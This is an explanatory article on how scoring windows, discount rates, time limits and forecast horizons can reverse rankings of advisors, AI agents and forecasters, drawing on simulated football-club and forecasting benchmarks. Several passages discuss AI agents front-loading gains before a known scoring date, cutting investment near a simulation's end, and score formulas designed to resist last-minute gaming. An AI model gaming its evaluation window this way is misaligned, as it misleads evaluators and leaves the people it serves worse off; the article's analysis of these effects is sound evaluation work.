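# How the choice of scoring window decides which AI advisors look competent

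## What a scoring window is and when it reverses a ranking

A scoring window is the period whose results count towards an advisor's score. An advisor here is any person or system that others judge by the results of its recommendations, forecasts or decisions. Examples include fund managers, economic forecasters, a chatbot that someone asks about a job offer, and an AI agent that runs a small company. The window closes on the scoring date, and any later results of the advice don't count.

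People usually choose the end date of a scoring window for practical reasons. Companies report by the quarter, tournaments have to award prizes, and AI developers want to compare two models before a newer one replaces them. But good advice often makes results worse at first, and bad advice can improve them for a while, so two advisors can swap ranks when the window gets longer, even if neither does anything differently. A swap caused only by a change in the scoring window is called a ranking reversal. In one simulation of a football club, the ranking reversed at year 5.

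### Where the curves cross

Write r(t) for an advisor's result in month t, in money or any other unit that adds up. The score for a window of H months is the sum

S(H) = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(H).

Plotting S(H) against H gives each advisor a cumulative curve. Advisor A ranks above advisor B on exactly those scoring dates where A's curve lies above B's, so the ranking reverses where the curves cross and nowhere else. If A's curve never falls below B's, no scoring date can put B ahead. (Reporting a monthly average makes no difference, because it divides both totals by the same H.)

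Suppose advisor A tells a factory to skip maintenance, which gains the factory 10 a month for six months and then loses it 5 a month. Advisor B tells the factory to retrain its staff, which loses it 2 a month for three months and then gains it 6 a month.

| Scoring date (month) | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| 3 | 30 | −6 | 36 |
| 6 | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| 9 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
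| 10 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 11 | 35 | 42 | −7 |
| 12 | 30 | 48 | −18 |

A leads 60 to 12 at month 6 and 40 to 36 at month 10, but B leads 42 to 35 at month 11. From month 7 onwards, A's lead shrinks by 11 a month, so if results build up evenly within each month, B overtakes A a little over a third of the way through month 11.

B earns more than A from month 7, but the totals don't reflect this until four months later. A's lead is widest at month 6, just before the losses begin, so a large lead on the scoring date isn't evidence that the ranking will hold.

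Earning more in most periods also doesn't guarantee that a project will ever take the lead in total returns. *Ranking investment projects* (Foster and Mitra, 2003) compares a project that returns −2, 2, 3, 4 and 3 over five years with one that returns −6, 3, 4, 6 and 2. The second project earns more in three of the five years. Its running totals are −6, −3, 1, 7 and 9, against −2, 0, 3, 7 and 10 for the first, so it draws level in the fourth year but never leads.

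### Choosing a discount factor is also choosing a window

Some evaluators discount later results instead of setting a closing date. They pick a discount factor d between 0 and 1 and multiply each period's result by d once for every period before it. With d = 0.9, the first month counts in full, the second at 90%, and the third at 81%. Discounting doesn't avoid the choice of a window, as the same two advisors show.

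Let both streams run on indefinitely. A earns 12 a month more than B in months 1 to 3 and 4 a month more in months 4 to 6. From month 7, B earns 11 a month more than A. A's discounted lead is

12(1 + d + d²) + 4(d³ + d⁴ + d⁵) − 11(d⁶ + d⁷ + d⁸ + …).

The last bracket sums to d⁶/(1 − d). Multiplying everything by 1 − d, which is positive and so leaves the sign alone, turns the expression into

12 − 8d³ − 15d⁶.

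This falls steadily as d rises, so there is only one tie. If x = d³, the tie occurs where 15x² + 8x − 12 = 0, whose positive root is x = 2/3. The threshold for d is therefore the cube root of 2/3, or about 0.874. A wins below it and B wins above it.

A monthly factor of 0.874 is a very steep discount. Over twelve months it compounds to 16/81, so a result counts for about a fifth as much as the same result a year earlier. This is equivalent to an interest rate of about 14.5% a month. At any ordinary financial rate, B wins by a wide margin. Foster and Mitra recount that the economist Irving Fisher was already using tie rates like this one in 1930 to separate the rates that favour one project from those that favour its rival.

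For streams like these, the discounted total equals a weighted average of the scores over every possible window. The one-month window has weight 1 − d, the two-month window (1 − d)d, the three-month window (1 − d)d², and so on. This average is also an advisor's expected score when the closing date is random and each month that counts has a chance of 1 − d of being the last. At the threshold, windows of ten months or fewer carry about 74% of the weight and A wins all of them, but B's larger wins in the longer windows make the two advisors' averages equal.

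It follows that if one advisor's curve is sometimes above and never below the other's, no constant discount factor can reverse the order either. But two curves can cross even when every constant discount factor ranks them the same way. In Foster and Mitra's opening example, one project costs $10 million and returns $5 million after a year and $8 million after two. The other costs $12 million and returns $10 million and then $3 million. At a discount factor of x, the first project leads by 2 − 5x + 5x² (in millions), which is positive for every x. But an evaluator who stops counting after one year finds the first project at −5 and the second at −2. The second project takes the lead after one year and loses it after two, and an evaluator who varies only the discount rate would not detect this.

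The never-below condition becomes necessary as well as sufficient when the discount factor can differ from year to year, because a closing date is the limiting case of a factor that stays at 1 up to that date and then drops to 0.

### Working time and task difficulty

The scoring window is easy to confuse with the time an advisor has to do the work. If an agent has two hours to write a program and is scored on the program's savings and faults over a year, the scoring window is the year.

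On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that the evaluation group METR released in 2024, the ranking of AI agents and human experts depended on working time. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports that the top AI agents scored four times as high as the human experts when each had two hours, but the humans outscored the agents two to one when each had 32 hours. The two conditions differed in how long participants could work before grading, not in how long their results counted.

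That human advantage no longer holds on all long tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave people and models the same budget for designing AI experiments, 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

The ranking of AI models still changes with working time. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) set 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours, then tested six of its models again at fractions of those limits. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full one. Fable drew level at a quarter and led by 10 points at the full limit. The crossing rule applies here too, but the curves show quality of work against hours allowed rather than accumulated results. Each doubling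 of the limit added roughly 5 points for Astra, while the gain for the Claude models grew from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) compared 135 submissions by nine agents on open research problems and found no evidence that longer runs gave better submissions. But the agents decided for themselves how long to run, and the slow agents tended to be the weak ones, so the comparison is a poor guide to what extra hours would do for any given agent. OWE-Bench is better evidence on that question because its researchers assigned the time limits.

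"Time horizon" in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of tasks, which is different from a scoring window. METR's staff estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to that human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. An agent with a four-hour time horizon may well finish a four-hour task in under an hour, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The time horizon doesn't measure whether the work still looks good a month later. METR has since added tasks that take people far longer, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, but this doesn't change the scoring window. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses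 "horizon" in another sense, for the number of steps a task requires.

### Timing, noise, or a response to the date

Two rankings of the same advisors can disagree for several reasons when the only visible difference is the scoring date. The effects of their advice may arrive at different times, as with A and B. There may be too few settled outcomes, so that the order is partly luck. Or the advisors may know the date and act on it. These causes can also operate together, but they need different fixes. More cases would reduce the noise. A longer window or a closing value would address timing. A closing value is an estimate, added on the last day, of the decisions' future gains and losses. If advisors respond to a known closing date, a random one might help.

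If timing causes the reversal, the same advisor should lead at short windows each time the test is repeated on fresh cases, and the other should overtake it at roughly the same window length H. An evaluator who keeps dated results can check this by recomputing the score for every H on both the original and the new cases. Ideally, the evaluator can also identify the late-arriving effect, such as the repair bills that follow skipped maintenance.

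Noise alone can often reverse a ranking. Two equally good advisors may have monthly results that differ only by luck. If the gap between them is independent each month and follows a bell curve around zero, whoever leads at month 6 will be behind at month 12 a quarter of the time. A single reversal between two dates is therefore weak evidence of anything. Error bars can also be very wide. METR (2026) put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

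To rank two advisors, we need the error bar on the difference between their scores, preferably on the same cases, so that luck that affects both cancels out. At the full limit in OWE-Bench, the separate 95% intervals for Fable 5.2 (46.2 to 63.0) and Astra (36.5 to 51.9) overlap, but when the two are compared task by task, the interval for Fable's lead is 3.7 to 17.1 points, which excludes zero. At a sixteenth of the limit and below, Fable beat Astra on at most 4 of the 26 tasks. Luck is a poor explanation for both results, so the reversal looks real, at least for these tasks.

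A similar reversal on another benchmark is less certain. In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents one hour for each of 85 tasks in scientific code and tracked how many they had solved over time. At ten minutes, Astra had solved 49.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 had solved 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes and finished ahead, 67.1% to 63.1%. The early gap is large, and Astra clearly levelled off, gaining only 2 points between minutes 20 and 60. But Fable attempted each task only once, and Geng and colleagues warn against treating the order at the top as statistically established, so Fable may only have caught up with Astra.

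Geng and colleagues computed those curves from runs in which every agent had an hour. An agent with a ten-minute limit might have worked differently from the start, and rescoring those runs can't show whether it would have. To find out whether an advisor responds to the date, an evaluator has to change the date the advisor is given, keep everything else the same, and look at what happens before the deadline.

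Cole and colleagues ran this test on working time by telling Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours instead of four, on the same task with the same tools. With the longer limit, it scored 14.3 points higher on designing an aircraft (95% interval 8.2 to 20.7) and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges (3.6 to 10.5). Most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours (38 of 48 on the aircraft and 40 of 48 on the storm surges), and no run hit its limit. The stated limit changed how Opus planned, and when told it had four hours, it often stopped work on the aircraft after roughly one. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 worked the same hours and scored the same on the aircraft whether it was told it had eight hours or sixteen, so the effect of a stated limit differs between models and can change a ranking by itself.

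*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports similar evidence from an agent built on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The prompts were almost identical apart from the stated time limit and the reminders of time left, but the agent's performance at the same elapsed time varied significantly with the time limit it was given.

Both experiments changed a limit on work. The equivalent test for a scoring window is to give otherwise identical advisors different scoring dates and compare their results in the months before the earlier date. If the scoring date affects only which results are counted, and not the advice, both groups should have similar results in those months. If the advisors with the earlier date show larger gains before it and larger losses afterwards, they are front-loading, which means bringing visible gains inside the window at the expense of later results. A's record of six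 months at +10 and then a steady −5 fits either explanation. A may have given the same advice it would have given under any scoring date, or it may have known it would be scored at month 6 and advised accordingly.

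## A football club run for twenty simulated years

FM-Bench (Football Management Benchmark), released in August 2026, has a language model run a football club for 20 in-game years. Its designers published season-by-season results for some runs, so readers can compare how the same managers rank on different scoring dates.

Each run starts with a draft, in which the model picks a squad on the same budget as its 15 rivals. The simulation stops 340 to 400 times for decisions about transfers, contracts, line-ups and spending on the stadium, training ground and youth academy. It shows the model only a rough band for each player's ability and hides the lowest price a seller would accept. Some spending takes years to pay off. Academy players, for example, are cheap but start weak and improve slowly. The club's board can fire the model, which may then restart up to three times with a penalty to its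 score.

In the main version, 15 models each played against 15 scripted clubs in three worlds generated from different random seeds. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with an average score of 90.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with 36.9. A careful hand-written script scored 17.1, and another script that could read all the hidden information scored 95.5.

Six people also played the game, all for the first time. The board dismissed four of them for good before year 13, and the other two scored 74.6 and 60.0. One person released cheap reserves to shorten the squad list, then found that the club needed them when the first eleven got tired or injured.

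### The leader at year 10 finished twelfth

In the world generated from seed 1, the ranking at year 5 was only weakly related to the final ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.19 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). The correlation with the final ranking was about 0.48 at year 10, calculated from the published scores, and 0.78 at year 15. DeepSeek V4 Pro led at years 5 and 10 but finished 12th, while xAI's Grok 4.5 rose from 13th at year 5 to finish third.

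The season table also shows what the early leader and the eventual winner had at each date (money in millions of credits):

| Year | Model | Rank | Honours points | Net worth | Squad value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 | 140 | 385 | 124 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 140 | 293 | 130 |
| 10 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 | 480 | 638 | 111 |
| 10 | Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 480 | 470 | 218 |
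| 15 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 820 | 732 | 110 |
| 15 | Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 900 | 1,048 | 443 |
| 20 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12 | 1,080 | 996 | 163 |
| 20 | Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 1,400 | 1,742 | 634 |

The two clubs had won equal honours at years 5 and 10, so DeepSeek's lead over Fable came from its higher net worth. But Fable's squad was worth almost twice as much as DeepSeek's at year 10. Over the next five years, Fable's net worth grew by 578 million and DeepSeek's by 94 million, and Fable overtook DeepSeek on score.

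Squad value at year 10 only partly predicted the final ranking. The two models with the most valuable squads at that point, Fable and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, finished first and second. But Grok and Kimi K2.6 finished third and fourth, even though their year-10 squads were worth less than DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek's early lead over Fable was also small, at 2.5 points in year 5 and 2.6 in year 10. Ten of the 15 models were within five points of each other at year 5, so a little luck could have reshuffled them. Luck matters a lot in this simulator, where the final scores of four models varied by more than 20 points between seeds. Fable's eventual lead over DeepSeek is less likely to be due to luck, at 15.6 points on seed 1 and 11.8 on average over the three seeds. The published year-by-year rankings for the main version cover only seed 1, so we can't tell from them whether DeepSeek tends to start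 well or did so only once.

FM-Bench also put all 15 models and the hand-written script into one shared world, where they competed for the same players. Early scores were much more informative there. In that world's season table, the rank correlation between the models' scores at year 5 and at the end is about 0.69, partly because the two weakest models at year 5 later used up their restarts and stayed at the bottom. Fable led at years 5, 10, 15 and 20. This is also only one world, but it suggests that the 0.19 correlation on seed 1 may be unusually low.

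In the shared world, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was top of the league at year 5, but it lost its job twice late in the run and finished 13th overall. Its early lead was only in the league table. By year 5 its net worth was already slightly negative and its overall score ranked 13th of the 15 models, so an evaluator could have seen the problem in the club's accounts without a longer window. Gemini made 452 transfer offers over the run, compared with Fable's 91, and its notes in each crisis went back to short-term fixes. That looks more like a lack of planning than an attempt to look good on a particular date.

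### Another simulator, with more repeats

*FromPitch2Board* (Zang, 2026) ran a larger comparison over a shorter period in a different football simulator. It tested four pairings of a model with a scaffold, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. Each pairing played three seasons from the same 32 starting points.

In the first season, DeepSeek V4 Pro in Anthropic's Claude Code took 2.8 more league points than the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash in a simple scaffold, with a standard error of 2.5. In the third season, Flash took 6.2 more points than Pro, with a standard error of 2.1. In total points, calculated from rounded season averages, Pro was about 1.5 ahead after two seasons, but Flash was about 4.5 ahead after three.

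Pro's first-season lead could easily be luck. The swing between the first and third seasons was 9.0 points with a standard error of 3.7, which is better evidence that the two pairings' results changed differently over time. But the 32 starting points came from only eight seeds, so the result is borderline.

Zang also ran the Pro pairing for ten seasons in two of the four scenarios. The pairing peaked at 85.4 points in season 3 and fell to 47.1 in season 6. Its squad had shrunk from an average of 22.6 players after season 2 to 12.3 after season 5, largely because contracts expired. In season 3 alone, an average of 6.9 players left at the end of their contracts, while the agent bought 1.1. The simulator doesn't let agents renew contracts or see when they end, so its rules partly explain the decline. A test that stopped at season 3 would have measured the club at its peak. Over the full decade,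 the agent still beat a simple scripted manager by 602 points to 389.

### What the score does to a late sprint

A model that knows when the run ends might try to improve its score at the last minute. FM-Bench's scoring formula makes several ways of doing this unprofitable. For a club that completes the run and has added to its net worth, the score is

S = 18 ln(1 + H/60) + 10 ln(1 + V/40) + 6 ln(1 + M/80).

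H is the total honours points from all seasons. V is the net worth the club has added, based on an average over the last three seasons, and M is the value of its squad. V and M are in millions of credits. If the club has lost value, the V term becomes a penalty.

The honours term discourages a successful club from sacrificing everything for one last trophy. A league title is worth 100 honours points, and because of the logarithm the first title adds 17.7 to the score, the second 8.7 and the third 5.9. For a club with ten titles and no other honours, an eleventh adds only 1.6. The deterrent is weak for a club that has won nothing, since a title in year 20 would still add the full 17.7.

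Averaging net worth over three seasons means a windfall in the final season counts for only a third as much. The formula also subtracts any transfer fees the club still owes, so a manager can't inflate the score by buying players in instalments due after the scoring date. But it doesn't subtract future wages, so if a manager signs a player to a five-year contract in year 19, most of the wages fall outside the window.

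The discount on hoarded cash discourages a last-minute fire sale. Net worth includes players at 80% of their market value and cash in full up to three times the annual wage bill. Cash above that limit counts at 30%. If a club already over the limit sells a player at his market value of 10 million, it loses 8 million in squad value and adds only 3 million in counted cash, so its net worth falls by 5 million. If all cash counted in full, the same sale would raise net worth by 2 million.

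The discount also rewards the opposite trade, which is buying players with excess cash. A club that spends 10 million of its excess on a player worth 10 million raises its net worth by 5 million. The designers intended this because they wanted managers to use their money. In year 19 of the shared world, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that it should turn its discounted reserves into young players, but it finished with about 2.1 billion credits idle.

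Squad value, the last term, is a rough closing value, since good players can still win matches or bring in transfer fees after year 20. A manager who sells the team or lets contracts run out before the end loses points on this term. A manager could try to exploit it by buying many players just before the scoring date. But unless the club is spending excess cash, buying a player at a fair price cuts its net worth by 20% of the price, and the squad term has the smallest weight of the three. The designers rejected an earlier version of the formula because it made such buying profitable again. They say their tests support the current protection, but they haven't proved that it always works.

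A model also can't lock in a good early result by getting itself fired. If a run ends for good at year t, the formula multiplies a positive score by 0.8(t/20)^1.5, which leaves about 28% of it at year 10. Agents in *CEO-Bench* (2026), which simulates a startup, have the simpler goal of maximising their cash balance.

### Cutting investment as the end approaches

The models that scored highest in FM-Bench tended to cut back on long-term investments near the end. The designers compared the yearly rate of facility upgrades and youth academy promotions in years 17 to 20 with the rate in years 2 to 16. Across the 15 models, the correlation between this change and the final score was −0.58, so larger cuts went with higher scores. Fable went from 2.4 such actions a season to 0.8. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 2.4 to 3.3, was still building facilities in year 19, and came 13th on average.

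The evidence for this pattern is suggestive at best. On the individual seeds, the correlations were −0.31, −0.34 and −0.28. With 15 models, chance would produce correlations at least that strong between a fifth and a third of the time. Averaging over seeds gives a stronger correlation of −0.58, perhaps because it removes some of the noise, and chance would produce one that strong only about one time in 40. But the designers also examined several other behaviours, which made it more likely that one would stand out by luck. Muse Spark raised its late investment and still came fifth on average. And good managers may already have built most of what was worth building by year 17, in which case they would have cut back whatever the end date.

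If the pattern is real, whether it reflects good management depends on what happens after year 20. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes tasks that end at a fixed time from tasks that continue but that researchers cut off for convenience. In a task that ends at a fixed time, the best action can depend on how much time is left. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can stay in a safe state, which gives no points, or jump into a trap. Jumping earns 1 point, but the agent loses a point for every step it spends in the trap afterwards. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step.

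Pardo and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated one-legged robot that earned reward for moving forward. When its controller was given the time remaining, the robot learned to throw itself forward at the end of the run. This maximised the distance covered, but the robot would have fallen over if the run had continued. They also trained a controller with an estimate of future reward added at each cut-off. Its training runs lasted only 200 steps, but it learned to hop for at least a million.

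FM-Bench ends after twenty years, so it is sensible for a model to stop funding a facility it will never use. At a real club, the same habit could leave the next manager with an ageing training ground and few young players coming through. Fable's club was not obviously depleted at the end. On seed 1, it had the highest net worth of any model's club and was level with Grok's for the most valuable squad. But those figures don't show how the club would have done in years 21 to 25, after four years of lower investment.

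Running the finished clubs for another five years under the same scripted manager would show whether the cuts did any damage, and repeating the test with a different end date would show whether the date caused the cuts. The benchmark already allows runs of different lengths (Zang lists a range of 5 to 20 years), but its designers have reported results only from 20-year runs.

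## Forecasting tournaments: near questions, far questions and questions that settle early

The simulated football clubs all closed their books in the same year, but in a forecasting tournament each question has its own closing date. One question may be about next month's inflation and another about whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the event or date that settles it. If a tournament publishes scores before all its questions have settled, those scores come mostly from short-horizon forecasts. They can also come disproportionately from questions about events that happened sooner than expected, which causes a separate bias.

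The usual measure for yes/no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

### Eight horizons on one leaderboard

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on two kinds of new questions every two weeks. Software generates "dataset" questions from public statistics, such as the number of protests in a country. For each of these, a forecaster gives eight probabilities, one for each settlement date: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead, then one, three, five and ten years. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and each needs only one forecast.

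The human comparison group last made forecasts in 2024, so its three-year forecasts settle in 2027 and its ten-year forecasts in 2034. The main results in the 2025 paper pool the four horizons up to 180 days. Over those horizons, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) did better than the best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a Brier score of 0.096 against 0.122.

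Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* puts the gap at 0.020 by late 2025, with superforecasters at 0.081 and GPT-4.5 at 0.101. By summer 2026 the gap had probably closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of equal accuracy. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. Two xAI systems had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and Google DeepMind's had 0.14. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

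A high p-value shows only that the data can't distinguish the two. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that the results may shift as more questions settle, and that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from the 2024 human forecasts, which gets less reliable every year. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The announcement gives no breakdown by forecast horizon, so it isn't evidence of parity at any one horizon. The waiting times suggest short horizons matter a lot for new systems. A system joins the preliminary leaderboard about ten days after its first forecasts, when only its 7-day forecasts can have settled. Seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard. The main leaderboard requires 50 days, by which time the 30-day forecasts from the first round have also settled. The institute says its own checks suggest the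 preliminary rankings are stable, but rankings that are stable for months can still change at a three-year horizon.

ForecastBench's method for comparing forecasters who answered different questions has a related limit. Because questions vary widely in difficulty, ForecastBench adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested systems on past ForecastBench questions at horizons of 7, 30 and 90 days and found that difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance. For dataset questions, ForecastBench estimates difficulty with a model that has one term for the forecaster and one for the question. In such a model, one forecaster's advantage over another is the same on every question. If one system were better at one-week forecasts and another at one-year forecasts, the model couldn't represent this,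 and their ranking would depend on how many questions of each kind had settled.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, ran a separate comparison in early 2026. Ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answered the same 99 questions, which all settled between January and May. The bot team scored −1.25 against the professionals (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal accuracy. On a yes/no question, the bots would score −1.25 by giving the true outcome a 49.4% probability when the professionals gave it 50%. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03, which corresponds to giving the true outcome about 41% when the professionals gave it 50%.

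The professionals were ahead of the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so a few unusual questions could move the average in either direction. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Metaculus doesn't split the comparison by horizon, and a tournament that ends within five months can't test forecasts for the following year.

Splitting these results by horizon would also require many more settled questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate in *Foresight Arena* that an 80% chance of detecting a Brier advantage of 0.02 over a prediction market requires about 350 settled yes/no forecasts, and an advantage of 0.01 requires about 1,400. These figures assume that the forecaster typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points, and other comparisons will need different numbers. But a benchmark that ranked forecasters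 separately at eight horizons would need samples of roughly this size at each one.

### Rankings that do change with the horizon

Some smaller studies report results by horizon. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared language models with prediction-market prices at different times before each event settled. Some models beat the market at longer horizons, but the market was most accurate near the end because its prices reflected breaking news faster. An evaluator who scored only the last three hours would prefer the market, but might prefer a model if they scored only the earlier forecasts.

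*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) asked models to estimate economic indicators before their official release and scored them against the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg, where zero matches the consensus. When the researchers scored each model's median forecast from one day before the release instead of its final forecast, Qwen3-235B (−0.007) overtook GPT-5 (−0.017). That change in order could easily be due to chance, since Qwen's 90% interval runs from −0.033 to +0.009. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score changed much more, falling from −0.029 to −0.132, below that of a simple statistical model.

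Horizon also changes how hard the questions are for everyone. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) takes its questions from a simulated world, so long-range questions can be settled without waiting years. The average Brier score of its nine selected models was 0.205 at 30 turns ahead and 0.264 at 210 turns, with a peak of 0.287 in between. At the longest horizon, the models would have done better on average by always answering 50%. Two equally skilled forecasters would therefore get different raw scores if they answered different mixes of near and far questions.

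### When only the surprises have settled

Suppose a tournament has 100 questions of the form "Will this happen by the end of the year?" Twenty of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. One forecaster gives every event a 60% chance. Another gives every event a 20% chance, which matches how often the answer is yes.

A question settles as yes as soon as its event happens, but it can settle as no only on 31 December. So after three months five questions have settled, all as yes. The first forecaster's Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and the second's is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64.

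| Scoring date | Questions settled | Share settled "yes" | Always 60% | Always 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 | 100% | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 6 months | 10 | 100% | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 9 months | 15 | 100% | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Year end | 100 | 20% | 0.32 | 0.16 |

At the end of the year, the first forecaster scores 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.32. The second scores 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16 and wins.

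In the first section, the lead between the factory advisors shrank month by month before they changed places, but here the worse forecaster leads by the same amount until the last day. More questions wouldn't correct the ranking sooner, because a tournament with 10,000 of them would still show scores of 0.16 and 0.64 until then. A forecaster who said 100% to every question would have a perfect score of zero until 31 December, when it would rise to 0.80.

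Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. Whenever he scored the forecasts before all the scheduled dates had passed, the forecaster appeared to have set the probabilities too low. He then looked at 2,018 settled Metaculus questions, of which only 35 had a scheduled date still in the future, such as whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of "yes" among questions with the same forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

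The effect can be much stronger when most questions take a long time to settle. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 41 questions about when something would happen in AI. Seven had settled, six of them earlier than forecasters had expected. The questions about slower developments were still open, so these seven are weaker evidence than they seem that forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress. The author recognised the problem and used all 41 questions to work out how many should have settled by then according to the forecasts.

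The solution is to set a date for each question in advance and leave the question out of the score until then, even if the answer arrives sooner. In the example, the tournament would publish nothing until the end of the year. Lehmann points out that this can mean discarding answers that everybody already knows. The method also works for questions that can only settle early as "no", such as whether a minister will stay in office all year, where the bias is in the opposite direction.

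An organiser who can't wait a year can ask at the start for forecasts for earlier dates too. Suppose both forecasters also estimate how likely each event is by the end of March, spreading their probabilities evenly over the year. The first says 15% and the second 5%. At the end of March all 100 of these shorter questions settle, five of them as "yes". The first forecaster scores 0.0575 and the second 0.0475, so the better forecaster is already slightly ahead. ForecastBench's dataset questions work this way. Each has eight dates, and nothing can settle before its date.

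ForecastBench's original design instead scores a forecast on an open market question against the crowd's latest forecast on the site the question came from. This is a closing value, and it works well in the example. Of the 95 questions still open after three months, 15 will come true, so a well-calibrated crowd would put each at about 16%. Across settled and open questions together, the first forecaster scores 0.194 and the second 0.034.

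The drawback of scoring open questions against the crowd's forecast is that a forecaster who knows better than the crowd scores worse until the question settles, while one who copies the crowd scores well. Models have copied the crowd when they could see its forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompt. Leaving out open questions avoids this problem but can bring back the early-settlement bias. Foresight Arena scores only settled markets, so the bias could affect its rankings if it scored a round before every market in it had reached its closing date.

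### Forecasters who would rather be right soon

The early-settlement bias arises after forecasters have submitted honest forecasts, but early settlement can also change what they forecast. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows this with a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the first game. If the remaining games are even, she has a 50% chance of winning the match in game two and a 25% chance of winning it in game three, or 75% in total. Her opponent can win the match only in game three.

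A forecaster gets a reward based on accuracy as soon as the match ends. If the forecaster values a reward after game two at 1 + r times the same reward after game three, the best forecast to report is

(p + er)/(1 + er),

where p is the true probability that Alice wins and e is the probability that she wins early. With r = 0.1, this gives 0.80/1.05, or about 76%. The forecaster gains by overstating Alice's chances because her early win is the only result that pays early. With r = 0, the best report is the honest 75%.

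Hoga and Lehmann then compared 775 Metaculus questions with fixed dates and 798 that could settle early only as "yes". They left out any question whose scheduled date hadn't passed, which removes the selection effect described above. Among 202 forecasters, events given a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time on the fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on those that could settle early. They report that the gap remained after they balanced the topics and compared each forecaster's two sets of forecasts.

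This is good evidence that people overestimate events with open dates, but weaker evidence that impatience is the reason, because forecasters would have to be very impatient for points on a website. Under the formula, someone who believes the probability is 17.1% but reports 25% must value an early reward at least 60% more than a late one. Adjusting for the slight overestimate on fixed-date questions lowers the minimum to about 40%.

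Another explanation is that people forget how rarely things change. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found the same overestimation, worse at longer horizons, on PredictionBook, a hobbyist site with no prizes or user rankings. Its author suggests that forecasters are reluctant to give low probabilities to plausible-sounding events when there is a lot of time left. Balancing the topics wouldn't remove this, because "Will it happen by June?" and "Who will win on Tuesday?" are different kinds of question even when both are about politics. A cleaner test would ask people the same open-date questions and vary only when they are rewarded.

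### Two reversals with other causes

Rankings of forecasters can also change for reasons with little or no connection to how long anyone waits. García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, predicted air pollution in the Spanish city of Elche one to seven days ahead. They measured how much smaller each method's error was than that of a "persistence" forecast, which assumes that pollution will stay at its latest level.

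The researchers first trained XGBoost, a machine-learning method, once on data up to 2022 and tested it on 2023. It beat persistence at all seven horizons, cutting the error by 23% to 30%. They then retrained it every month, as a city using the forecasts might, and tested it over 2020 to 2023. In this test, its error was 19% larger than that of persistence at one day, and it was clearly better only from five days onwards. SARIMA, an older statistical method, beat XGBoost at every horizon in the monthly test.

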